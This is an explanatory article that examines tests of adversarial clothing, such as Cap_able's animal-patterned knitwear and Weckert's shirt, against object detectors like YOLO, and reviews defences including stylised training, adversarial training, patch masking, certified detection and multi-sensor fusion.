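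These theories can each be partly true. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), training a network to withstand adversarial changes makes it drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less superposition. In a synthetic dataset where the researchers knew which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. The paper still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question, and none of these theories has been tested directly on people in patterned clothes.

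## What do the tests of animal-patterned knitwear show?

Cap_able, an Italian fashion company, sells knitwear with computed patterns meant to make detectors report an animal instead of a person. In *Fed up with facial recognition cameras monitoring your every move*, Gotkine describes for CNN a man in a colourful jumper walking up to a camera. A yellow box surrounds him, and the software identifies him as a giraffe.

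The published test behind such reports appears in a short design paper, *CAPABLE* (Didero and Conti, 2022). It describes seven garments in four patterns but lists only six: two sweatshirts, a T-shirt and three pairs of trousers. Rachele Didero co-founded the company, and Giovanni Maria Conti supervised the master's thesis from which it grew. They filmed models wearing the garments indoors and outdoors, standing still and moving, and ran YOLO on the recordings. Depending on the pattern, YOLO detected people, animals such as dogs, zebras and giraffes, or nothing at all. Its confidence in the animal detections ranged from 30% to 99%. Didero and Conti add that the lighting and the lustre of the yarn had a decisive effect.

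### What the percentages mean

A confidence score applies to a single box, so a score of 99% doesn't mean that the jumper works 99% of the time. A jumper that produces a giraffe box in 900 of 1,000 frames and one that does so in only two could both have scores ranging from 30% to 99%. The lower end may simply reflect the score threshold, which Didero and Conti don't give. Cap_able also released a printed T-shirt in 2025. According to Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right*, YOLO labels it an orange with up to 75% confidence, which is again a maximum score and not a success rate.

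Didero and Conti don't name the version of YOLO either, and a pattern that fools one version may fail on another. They don't report the number of frames or a success rate. They also don't say which garment produced which result, so all the giraffe detections could have come from one pattern.

In The Record's *Facial recognition's latest foe*, Didero puts the success rate with YOLO at around 60%, counting it as a success when the software identifies, for instance, a giraffe but not a human face. If the model used COCO's classes, it couldn't have identified anyone's face, because COCO has no face class. The figure probably refers to the label "person", and it's unclear whether it is a share of frames, videos or garments.

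The paper compares people wearing the garments only with people not wearing them. The results suggest that the clothes changed YOLO's output, but an ordinary jumper in loud colours might have done the same. The laboratory studies with random patterns make it unlikely that such a jumper would stop YOLO detecting a person, but they didn't count added animal boxes, so it might still produce those.

### A texture or a picture?

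The patent application for Cap_able's method, *Method for Manufacturing a Knitted Fabric Reproducing an Adversarial Image* (2024), describes a program that takes a precomputed image, shrinks it, reduces its colours to the few yarns that a knitting machine can handle, and turns each pixel into one stitch. These steps remove much of the fine detail. The application requires the whole image to be visible on the body, because folding or wrapping it would weaken the effect or, more likely, cancel it. If that is right, the image does not work as a texture, since any large enough piece of a texture should work.

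The knitted images may also depict animals. Dezeen's *Cap_able blocks facial recognition software with knitted clothing* describes wearers as identified with the animals whose print is part of the pattern, and a caption in The Record mentions images of zebras hidden in a hoodie. A knitted picture of a giraffe can have both the animal's neck and its patches. If YOLO labels it "giraffe", the result can't show whether the neck or the patches led to the label.

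It is also debatable whether the label would be a mistake, as with a sculpture of a cat, but the position of the box would help show what the detector responded to. A small box around one knitted animal suggests that the detector recognised a picture of an animal, while a box around the whole man, like the one in Gotkine's report, is harder to explain that way.

The "people" in Didero and Conti's results are ambiguous too. TrendWatching mentions a jumper that the software detects as a crowd of tiny people. A person box could therefore mark the wearer, meaning the garment failed, or a small figure in the fabric. Counting person boxes without checking their positions would mix up the two cases.

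### Why an animal box says little about face recognition

Didero and Conti tested the clothes on YOLO, not on a face recognition system, although much of the coverage presents them as protection from face recognition. Domus' *A fashion brand wants to make you invisible to AI surveillance systems* (2026), for example, describes textiles designed to confuse facial recognition systems. Didero and Conti wanted to keep the wearer's face out of YOLO's bounding boxes, on the assumption that no software would then compute biometric data from it. They report that the faces of models wearing the garments stayed outside the boxes. Taken literally, this criterion would count the scene in Gotkine's report as a failure, because a box around the whole man contains his face. Presumably only boxes labelled "person" were meant to count.

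Face recognition usually uses its own detector to find faces. As Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) describe in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, this detector scans the image and draws a box around each face. The program then locates the eyes, nose and mouth, aligns the face, converts its geometry into a "faceprint" and compares that with stored ones. None of these steps requires a box around the body, and a jumper leaves the face uncovered.

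A developer could still build a system that looks for faces only inside person boxes. A jumper that removed the person box would then hide the face too, but only in frames where it worked. If it worked in 60% of frames and the frames were independent, the chance of staying hidden for ten frames would be $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. The real chance would be higher because successive frames are similar, but one clear frame may be enough for a face match.

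NtechLab, which sells face recognition software, ran its product on Cap_able's own demonstration video. Biometric Update's *designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* quotes NtechLab's communications director as writing that the software detected all the faces. NtechLab has an obvious interest in this result, and no one seems to have checked it independently. Detecting a face is also easier than identifying the person. Still, the result is expected from software that searches for faces directly, and Cap_able had no reason to publish footage in which its garments did badly.

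According to Cone Magazine, the garments are said to protect from all sides when the frame shows the whole body, but cameras can still recognise people when it shows only the face.

### What Cap_able wants to achieve

Didero and Conti wanted the company's clothes both to protect wearers and to make people aware of face recognition and its risks. The loud colours serve the second aim. In Politecnico di Milano's *The inventor of the sweaters that block facial recognition*, Didero points out that the patterns make the wearer highly visible to other people, and stresses that the clothes are legal because they leave the face uncovered. She bases her argument on consent, telling Cone Magazine that people can refuse cookies on a website but may not know that a camera is filming them in the street. She concedes that a garment may not always protect its wearer's identity, but says that its message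 remains.

A jumper can start a conversation about surveillance even if it doesn't fool a detector. But Didero and Conti also write that their fabrics can prevent face recognition cameras from detecting the wearer's biometric data, and a test with YOLO alone can't support that claim. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that people will mistakenly rely on such clothing. He sees no reason to trust it without serious testing, and notes that even clothing that has passed a test could stop working when the software is updated.

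### Tests by outsiders

In the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a reviewer walked past a home security camera that sends an alert when it detects a human, first in her usual clothes and then in each product. The garments from AntiAI Clothing and Yelo Pomelo set off no alert. The review lists Cap_able among the brands tested but gives no separate result for its clothes. The reviewer gives no counts and doesn't mention trying an ordinary garment in equally loud colours.

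Unlike the clothes, glasses that block or reflect infrared light did not prevent the alert but did stop the reviewer's iPhone from recognising her face. This supports treating person detection and face recognition as separate problems, although a phone held close to the face is a poor substitute for a street camera. The garments that avoided the alert did not fool a program that estimates the positions of a person's limbs.

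The Berlin artist Simon Weckert designed a shirt to remove the person box without producing an animal box instead. Weckert (2026) writes in *Digital Camouflage* that he tested the pattern on YOLO after computing it with open-source software from Hu and colleagues, who developed the all-over texture described earlier. He reports that YOLO stopped detecting the wearer as a person, but gives no success rate and notes that the result depends on the model, distance, angle and light.

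A reporter tried the shirt for 404 Media's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*. The green "person" box around him disappeared each time he held the shirt in front of him and came back when he took it away. The repetition makes a coincidence unlikely. But the shirt also covered his torso, which can hinder detection by itself, as Wu and colleagues' grey rectangles did. Holding up a plain shirt of the same size would have shown how much of the effect came from the pattern.

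Weckert made the shirt in response to police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a square in Berlin. According to MWN Lifestyle's *Artist's 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Can Fool AI Cameras* (2026), the pilot project there is designed to recognise dangerous situations and behaviour, not to identify faces. Person detection may well matter more in such a system than in face recognition. But if the software analyses posture, it might resemble the program that the clothes in the Mozilla review failed to fool. Weckert makes no claim about the Berlin system, which outsiders can't test.

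### A test that would separate the explanations

A better test would film the same person walking the same route in four jumpers of the same cut and yarn. The first would be plain, to show how often the detector errs without a pattern. The second would have an ordinary giraffe print, with patches but no picture of an animal. The third would have a computed pattern that has already produced giraffe boxes, and the fourth would have that pattern cut into squares and rearranged. The squares would need to be large enough to hold several patches, because smaller ones would destroy the local contours as well as the layout.

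Tests of these four jumpers cannot show whether the detector is responding to a picture of a giraffe or to computed details that have the same effect, because scrambling damages both. Testing a fifth jumper with an ordinary drawing of a giraffe would separate the two explanations. The table shows where the detector should draw giraffe boxes if only one explanation were true.

| Cause of the giraffe boxes | Giraffe print | Computed pattern | Scrambled pattern | Drawing of a giraffe |
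|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture of the coat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has the patches |
| Picture of the animal | No | Yes | Few or none | Yes |
| Computed details that depend on layout | No | Yes | Few or none | No |

Several causes could act together, so measurements are more useful than a yes-or-no result. For every jumper, the researchers should count lost person boxes and added animal boxes separately. They should also record where each box lies, the model and its settings, and the scores from before the threshold and non-maximum suppression. Otherwise, a change in settings could look like an effect of the jumper.

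Frames from the same walk are not independent tests, so the researchers should also count walks. If no giraffe box appears in 20 independent walks, the true rate per walk could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate the chance of 20 walks without one is about 5% ($0.86^{20}$). After 100 walks without one, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 3%.

Tests should include more than one person wearing the jumpers. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020) reviewed seven studies of adversarial hats, clothes and glasses. Six had between one and ten participants, and the number in the seventh was unknown. The paper recommends including people of different heights, weights and body shapes, and filming them from several sides. This matters for knitwear because a jumper stretches differently on each body, which changes the size and spacing of its pattern.

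The researchers could also settle the question about faces by running a face recognition system on the same recordings. They would need to compare each jumper with the plain one, because such systems also fail for reasons unrelated to clothing. Petrelli and colleagues found that face recognition performed poorly in live tests with cameras in a corridor and a hall, so they ran their larger experiment at a control gate, where people faced the camera.

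## Do other architectures, other training or added defences help?

A developer who wants a detector to handle patterned clothes can change its training images, choose a different design, or add a check before or after it runs. Researchers have tested all of these, but mostly on damaged photographs or on patterns computed to hide people, so the results are only indirect evidence about an ordinary giraffe print.

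### Training on stylised images

If a detector relies on texture because texture predicts the labels in its training images, training it on images with uninformative textures should push it towards other features. Geirhos and colleagues tried this with four versions of ResNet-50 as the backbone of Faster R-CNN. Some had been trained on Stylized-ImageNet, in which every photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues later rebuilt the four detectors in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019). The table gives mean average precision (mAP) on PASCAL VOC 2007.

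| Backbone's training images | Geirhos and colleagues | Michaelis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.7 | 78.9 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 70.6 | 75.1 |
| Both | 74.0 | 78.0 |
| Both, then ImageNet alone | 75.1 | 79.0 |

In the original test, the best backbone gained 4.4 points. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that shape features suit detection because boxes follow outlines, but the gains didn't rise with shape bias. The backbone trained only on stylised images had a shape bias of 81% and gained nothing. The best one finished its training on ordinary photographs, which, by Islam and colleagues' count of units, undid most of the shift towards shape. In the later test, where the ordinary detector was already eight points better, the gain shrank to 0.1 points, so the original gain may have depended on a weak starting point.

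Michaelis and colleagues also stylised the detection photographs, keeping the original boxes and labels. They tested Faster R-CNN on clean photographs and on copies with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and snow, each at five strengths.

| Training images | VOC, clean / damaged | COCO, clean / damaged | Cityscapes, clean / damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5 / 48.6 | 36.3 / 18.2 | 36.4 / 12.2 |
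| Stylised | 68.0 / 50.0 | 21.5 / 14.1 | 28.5 / 14.7 |
| Both | 80.4 / 56.2 | 34.6 / 20.4 | 36.3 / 17.2 |

Training on both sets improved every score on damaged photographs. It barely lowered scores on clean photographs from VOC and Cityscapes, but lowered the COCO score by 1.7 points. In the thickest simulated fog, it raised the Cityscapes score from 18.7 to 26.2. That would be useful for a camera in bad weather, but it may not help with a giraffe print, which replaces an object's texture with that of another class instead of hiding it as fog does.

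### Would this weaken the link between stripes and "zebra"?

In the earlier example with invented numbers, 950 of 1,000 zebras and 198 of 99,000 other objects had bold stripes, so 83% of the striped objects were zebras. Suppose a developer adds a stylised copy of every photograph, in a style that removes all the stripes. The copies add 1,000 zebras without stripes but no striped objects, so 83% of the striped objects are still zebras. Among objects without stripes, the share of zebras rises from about 0.05% to 0.5%. The copies can therefore teach the detector to recognise zebras without stripes, but they don't teach it to rely less on stripes when they are present.

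A real network learns all its features together, so training on stylised images might still make it give more weight to a person's outline relative to the stripes on her clothes. Michaelis and colleagues used paintings as styles, not animal coats, so their results don't show how well this would work. Adding photographs of people in zebra print, labelled "person", would be more direct. With 1,000 such people in the training set, the share of zebras among striped objects falls to 950 / (950 + 1,198), or 44%. However, the detector would also become less certain about a real zebra when only its flank is visible.

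### Does shape bias make a network robust?

If stylised images help with damaged photographs because they raise shape bias, other methods that raise shape bias should help too. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues tested this in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021), using a small classifier, ResNet-18, and 20 ImageNet classes. They turned the training photographs into black-and-white edge maps, which keep contours but remove texture, and trained one network on edge maps before adding ordinary photographs.

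Of 400 cue-conflict images, the network trained only on ordinary photographs classified 63 by shape. That number rose to 144 with stylised training images and 155 with edge maps, but only the stylised images made the network considerably more robust to damage such as blur. The most shape-biased network was trained on stylised edge maps, which contain none of the photographs' textures. Blending the ordinary photographs back in produced the most robust network but strongly reduced its shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes networks robust and that shape bias is a by-product.

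They also took a network trained on ordinary photographs and used stylised images to adjust only the scale and offset values in its normalisation layers. This raised its shape bias considerably. They infer that ordinary training already produces shape features, but that the network gives them little weight.

The study is good evidence against using shape bias to predict how a network will handle noise or blur. It is less relevant to patterned clothes, where texture and shape suggest different classes. There, a preference for shape could help directly, even if it does nothing against blur.

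### Wider pooling and help from language models

Two studies from 2026 offer other ways to raise shape bias. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, increased the max-pooling dilation in a trained CNN. A max-pooling layer keeps the largest value in a small window. With a dilation of 2, it skips every other position, so a 3 by 3 window spans 5 by 5 positions and later units receive input from a larger area. The layer has no weights, so the convolutional filters don't need retraining. The researchers trained only the final classification layer on each dataset.

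Accuracy rose from 84.7% to 86.4% on traffic signs but fell from 71.5% to 58.7% on dog breeds. Sawada and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that the network relies less on texture. However, they did not test cue-conflict images, and filters trained with normal pooling may work less well after the pooling is changed. Accuracy also fell slightly on sketches, which have almost no texture. If detectors lost accuracy as the network did on dog breeds, the loss would be serious, because the coat is also the easiest way to tell a zebra from a horse.

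Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, used language models to shape what an image classifier learns. In their explicit method, a language model converts a description of each class into a vector. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \frac{\lambda}{N^2}\,\lVert S_v - S_l \rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual loss for wrong labels and $N$ is the number of images in a batch. $S_v$ contains the similarity between the image features of every pair of images, $S_l$ contains the similarity between the descriptions of their classes, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. If the descriptions of a horse and a zebra have a similarity of 0.8 but the features of two photographs have a similarity of 0.3, that pair adds 0.25 to the squared difference.

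Their implicit method places a language-model block with fixed weights between the image network and the final classifier. Both methods shifted answers on cue-conflict images towards shape. The explicit method adds no computation after training, and it raised accuracy on the TinyImageNet dataset from 58.7% to 65.6%. The implicit method still runs the extra block after training, and it lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-10 dataset from 94.8% to 93.4%.

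A description of a zebra will probably mention its stripes, so language guidance could also strengthen the association between stripes and zebras that fools detectors. Gowda and colleagues tested only classification and leave detection to future work. Sawada and colleagues also tested only classifiers.

### Transformer detectors and newer versions of YOLO

Michaelis and colleagues tested detectors on damaged COCO photographs and found that the backbone mattered more than the head. Several detectors with the same ResNet-50 backbone but different heads all kept about 50% of their clean score. Faster R-CNN kept 50% with that backbone and 57% with the largest one tested. A better backbone therefore helps somewhat but uses more computation, and the drop is still large.

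Transformers do not seem immune to computed patterns. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports that patches computed using only a detector's output scores strongly suppressed detections in YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and substantially suppressed them in YOLOS, a transformer detector. One printed patch also changed YOLO's top label for a bicycle from "bicycle" at 0.95 to "motorbike" at 0.36, and a digital one changed the label for a boat from "boat" at 0.91 to "cat" at 0.92. *Vision Transformers* (2025) found that patches computed for CNN detectors also affect transformer classifiers.

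Newer versions of YOLO were not clearly more robust either. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested four versions on COCO with patches that were not optimised for detectors. YOLOv8 fell from 36.7 to 33.4 mAP and YOLOv11 from 45.7 to 41.5, each losing about 9% of its clean score. Adding image noise to the patched images lowered the scores to 15.9 and 25.5, but the comparison did not include noise alone, so it is unclear how much of that drop the patches caused.

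RT-DETR and RF-DETR, two recent designs that adapt DETR for real-time use, also haven't been tested with ordinary animal prints. Attention across the whole image could let the detector weigh a woman's face against the pattern on her jumper, but it could equally carry the pattern's features into the query responsible for her box. The design alone isn't enough to tell which effect is stronger.

### Detectors that take their labels from text

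COCO's fixed list has no accurate label for a patterned jumper. Open-vocabulary detectors, such as Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, let the user type in labels such as "giraffe-print jumper" without retraining the detector. A language model turns each label into a vector, and the detector scores a region by how well its features match that vector.

Adding an accurate label does not necessarily remove the wrong one. Suppose a region around the woman has raw scores of 3 for "person", 2 for "giraffe" and 4 for "giraffe-print jumper". With separate sigmoids, the final scores are 0.95, 0.88 and 0.98, so at a threshold of 0.5 the false giraffe label remains. With softmax over the three labels, "giraffe" falls to 0.09, but "person" also drops below the threshold, to 0.24. Without the jumper label, "person" would have scored 0.73.

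Letting users choose the labels also creates overlaps that COCO's classes avoid. "Person", "woman" and "pedestrian" all fit the same region, and class-wise non-maximum suppression (NMS) would keep a box for each. Rewording a label also changes its vector, which can change the scores for the same image.

More labels do not necessarily break the link between stripes and zebras either. In Hoak and McDaniel's test with 1,000 labels, "zebra" was still the most frequent label for striped images.

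Removing "giraffe" from the list of classes is a more reliable fix for a street camera, and it works for ordinary COCO detectors too, but the result depends on when the program removes it. In the earlier softmax example, the patched jumper left "person" at 0.18 and "giraffe" at 0.81. Deleting giraffe boxes from the output leaves the woman without a box at a threshold of 0.5, whereas deleting the raw giraffe score before the softmax brings "person" back to 0.95. Neither option suits a wildlife camera that has to count giraffes.

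### Adversarial training

Adversarial training shows a detector computed patterns while it is still learning. In its general form, it looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even for the worst pattern $\delta$ an attacker could choose:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x,\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta(x,\delta)$ is the detector's output for photograph $x$ with pattern $\delta$ added, and $y$ contains the correct boxes and labels. In practice, a program can search for a bad pattern but cannot prove that it has found the worst one. The method therefore gives evidence about the patterns tried but no guarantee about others.

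In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) computed a patch against YOLOv10, trained the detector with it, computed a new patch against the newly trained detector, and continued for five rounds. During training, each person had a 25% chance of carrying a patch. If patches appear on people too often, the detector may start to treat a patch as part of a person and report people who aren't there.

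Bayer and colleagues found that adversarial training hardly changed average precision for people on clean photographs, which went from 0.59 to 0.58. Plain grey patches lowered it to about 0.52 by covering part of the person, so the researchers measured how much further computed patches lowered it. When each training round used only the newest patch, the further drop averaged 0.10 and reached 0.16. Training with all earlier patches as well gave better protection. But patches from later rounds were stronger than those from the first and were also more effective against other detectors, so a defender's extra training can help an attacker find better patterns. The researchers conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough.

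Their patches were also small compared with clothes. In the main tests, a patch was half as wide as the shorter side of the person's box. In a box of 100 by 300 pixels, the patch covers 50 by 50 pixels, about 8% of the area.

Other studies report larger drops in accuracy. According to *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), every adversarial training scheme it reviewed for detectors lowered their accuracy. In *VanillaBench* (2026), ImageNet classifiers trained to withstand tiny changes to every pixel labelled 50% to 84% of clean images correctly, against 93.6% for the reference network. Resisting changes anywhere in an image is a different task from resisting a visible patch on a quarter of the people, which may explain why YOLOv10 lost so little accuracy.

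Earlier results may also have looked too good. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) found that previous work on detectors gave "a false sense of security". It reports much better results when the backbone is adversarially trained before being built into the detector.

Training a detector against patches that hide people may not help at all with an ordinary giraffe print, because those patches need not resemble a giraffe's coat. The equivalent defence would be to train the detector on images of people wearing animal prints.

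### Finding and masking the pattern

Another approach removes suspicious regions from the image before detection, without changing the detector. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, describe several ways to find these regions. LGS looks for unusually sharp changes in brightness, and Jedi looks for high-entropy regions, whose pixel values are hard to predict. SAC and NAPGuard use networks trained to locate patches.

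Defences that locate and mask patches do worse when a pattern covers a whole garment, because there is no compact patch to locate. Even a perfect mask would remove most of the person's body from the image. These defences also have trouble with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and computes a pattern to evade it.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, ASD, searches for strong contrasts at several scales. It uses a wavelet transform, which replaces each pair of neighbouring values $a$ and $b$ with a scaled sum $A$ and a difference $D$:

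$$A = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}},\qquad D = \frac{b-a}{\sqrt{2}}$$

It then applies the same step to the sums. For stripes one pixel wide with values of 30 and 220, the first-level differences have a size of about 134. If the stripes are two pixels wide and line up with the pairs, the first-level differences are 0 and the second-level differences are 190. So fine patterns appear at the first level and coarser ones at later levels. ASD does this along rows and columns, marks the places where the differences exceed a threshold, combines the marks from all levels into a mask, and blurs the parts of the image that the mask covers. A detector with adversarial training then processes the result, to handle patterns too faint for the mask.

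Zhang and colleagues report that this combination improved average precision by 21.73% over earlier defences against adaptive attacks. Part of their evidence that computed patterns stand out is a comparison with 16 random pieces of ordinary photographs, few of which are likely to contain bold prints. They acknowledge that conspicuous T-shirt patterns can have similar contrasts. ASD might therefore blur an ordinary zebra-print jumper, which could prevent a false zebra box, but it might blur a real zebra for the same reason.

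Clothing that covers a large area has defeated several defences, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*.

### Detection with a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no pattern within stated limits can cause a particular error. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) provides one against patches that hide objects. The method draws 30 horizontal and 30 vertical lines across the image and masks each side of each line in turn, which gives 120 masked images. It then runs an ordinary detector on all of them and on the original. If a patch lies entirely on one side of a line, masking that side removes it, and the detector may then find the object from what remains.

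Most boxes from the masked images duplicate boxes from the original image. ObjectSeeker deletes a masked-image box if more than 60% of its area lies inside an original box with the same label. It merges the remaining boxes into groups and adds them to the output. IoU would be a poor measure here because a box around half a person has a low IoU with a box around the whole person.

The proof has to allow for an attacker who controls the boxes from the original image. Let $m$ be a box found on an image without any patch pixels, and $g$ the object's true box. The final output then always contains a box with the right label that covers more than this share of the object:

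$$\frac{0.6\,|m| - |m \setminus g|}{|g|}$$

The term $|m \setminus g|$ is the area of $m$ outside the object. If the woman's true box is 100 by 300 pixels and $m$ fits her upper half exactly, the share is (0.6 × 15,000 − 0) / 30,000 = 0.3. A box labelled "person" will cover more than 30% of her, whatever the patch contains. To certify an object, the researchers repeat this check for every allowed position of the patch.

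In the main results, an object counts as certified if the guaranteed box covers any part of it, however small. The table shows the share of objects certified with YOLOR, a one-stage detector, against one square patch covering 1% of the image.

| Position of the patch | PASCAL VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 41.5% |
| Close to the object | 46.7% | 28.8% |
| On the object | 18.0% | 15.5% |

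The last row is the relevant one for clothes. The proof covers any pixel values, including ones that no printer could produce, so an object without a certificate may still be detected. But a jumper usually exceeds the limit. In a photograph of 1,000 by 600 pixels, 1% is a square 77 pixels wide, while the jumper of a woman standing near the camera might cover 150 by 170 pixels, or about 4%. To mask the whole jumper with a single line, ObjectSeeker would have to leave only her head or only her legs visible. If her trousers were patterned too, it could leave only her head.

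The guarantee also covers only missed objects. If the detector labels the woman both "person" and "giraffe", ObjectSeeker isn't designed to delete the giraffe box, and the masked images give the detector 120 more chances to produce one.

Accuracy on clean photographs fell from 94.3 to 92.9 on VOC and from 70.3 to 69.3 on COCO. The larger drawback is that the defence runs the detector 120 extra times. With eight graphics processors and other optimisations, Xiang and colleagues reached 25 frames per second on VOC images. They suggest that a real-time system could apply the defence to only some frames of a video.

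### Several frames and a second sensor

A video system can also combine ordinary detections from successive frames. The best rule depends on whether the pattern hides real objects or adds false ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a print hides a woman in 50% of frames and adds a giraffe box in 10%, independently from frame to frame. A program that accepts any label found in at least one of five frames misses her 3% of the time but reports a giraffe 41% of the time. If it requires three of the five frames, it reports a giraffe less than 1% of the time but misses her half the time. It could use the lenient rule for "person" and the strict one for "giraffe", but it would then report real giraffes later and less often.

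But successive frames are far from independent. If the woman stands still facing the camera, the detector may make the same error in all five frames, and no voting rule will correct it. Frames taken further apart, after she has turned or moved, give more independent evidence, but they delay the decision, and a car approaching a pedestrian may not have time to wait.

A second sensor can help if the pattern doesn't affect it. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, records a person's shape largely regardless of the colours printed on their clothes. A thermal camera measures heat radiation, so an ordinary print should affect it less than it affects a normal camera. But computed patterns can hide people from thermal detectors too, as described earlier, and some clothing is designed to evade both visible and thermal detectors at once.

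The system also needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. Suppose a camera misses the woman in 60% of frames and a thermal sensor misses her in 5%, and that these misses are independent. If a detection by either sensor is enough, the system misses her in 3% of frames but passes on both sensors' false alarms. If both must detect her, it misses her in 62% of frames, slightly more often than the camera alone.
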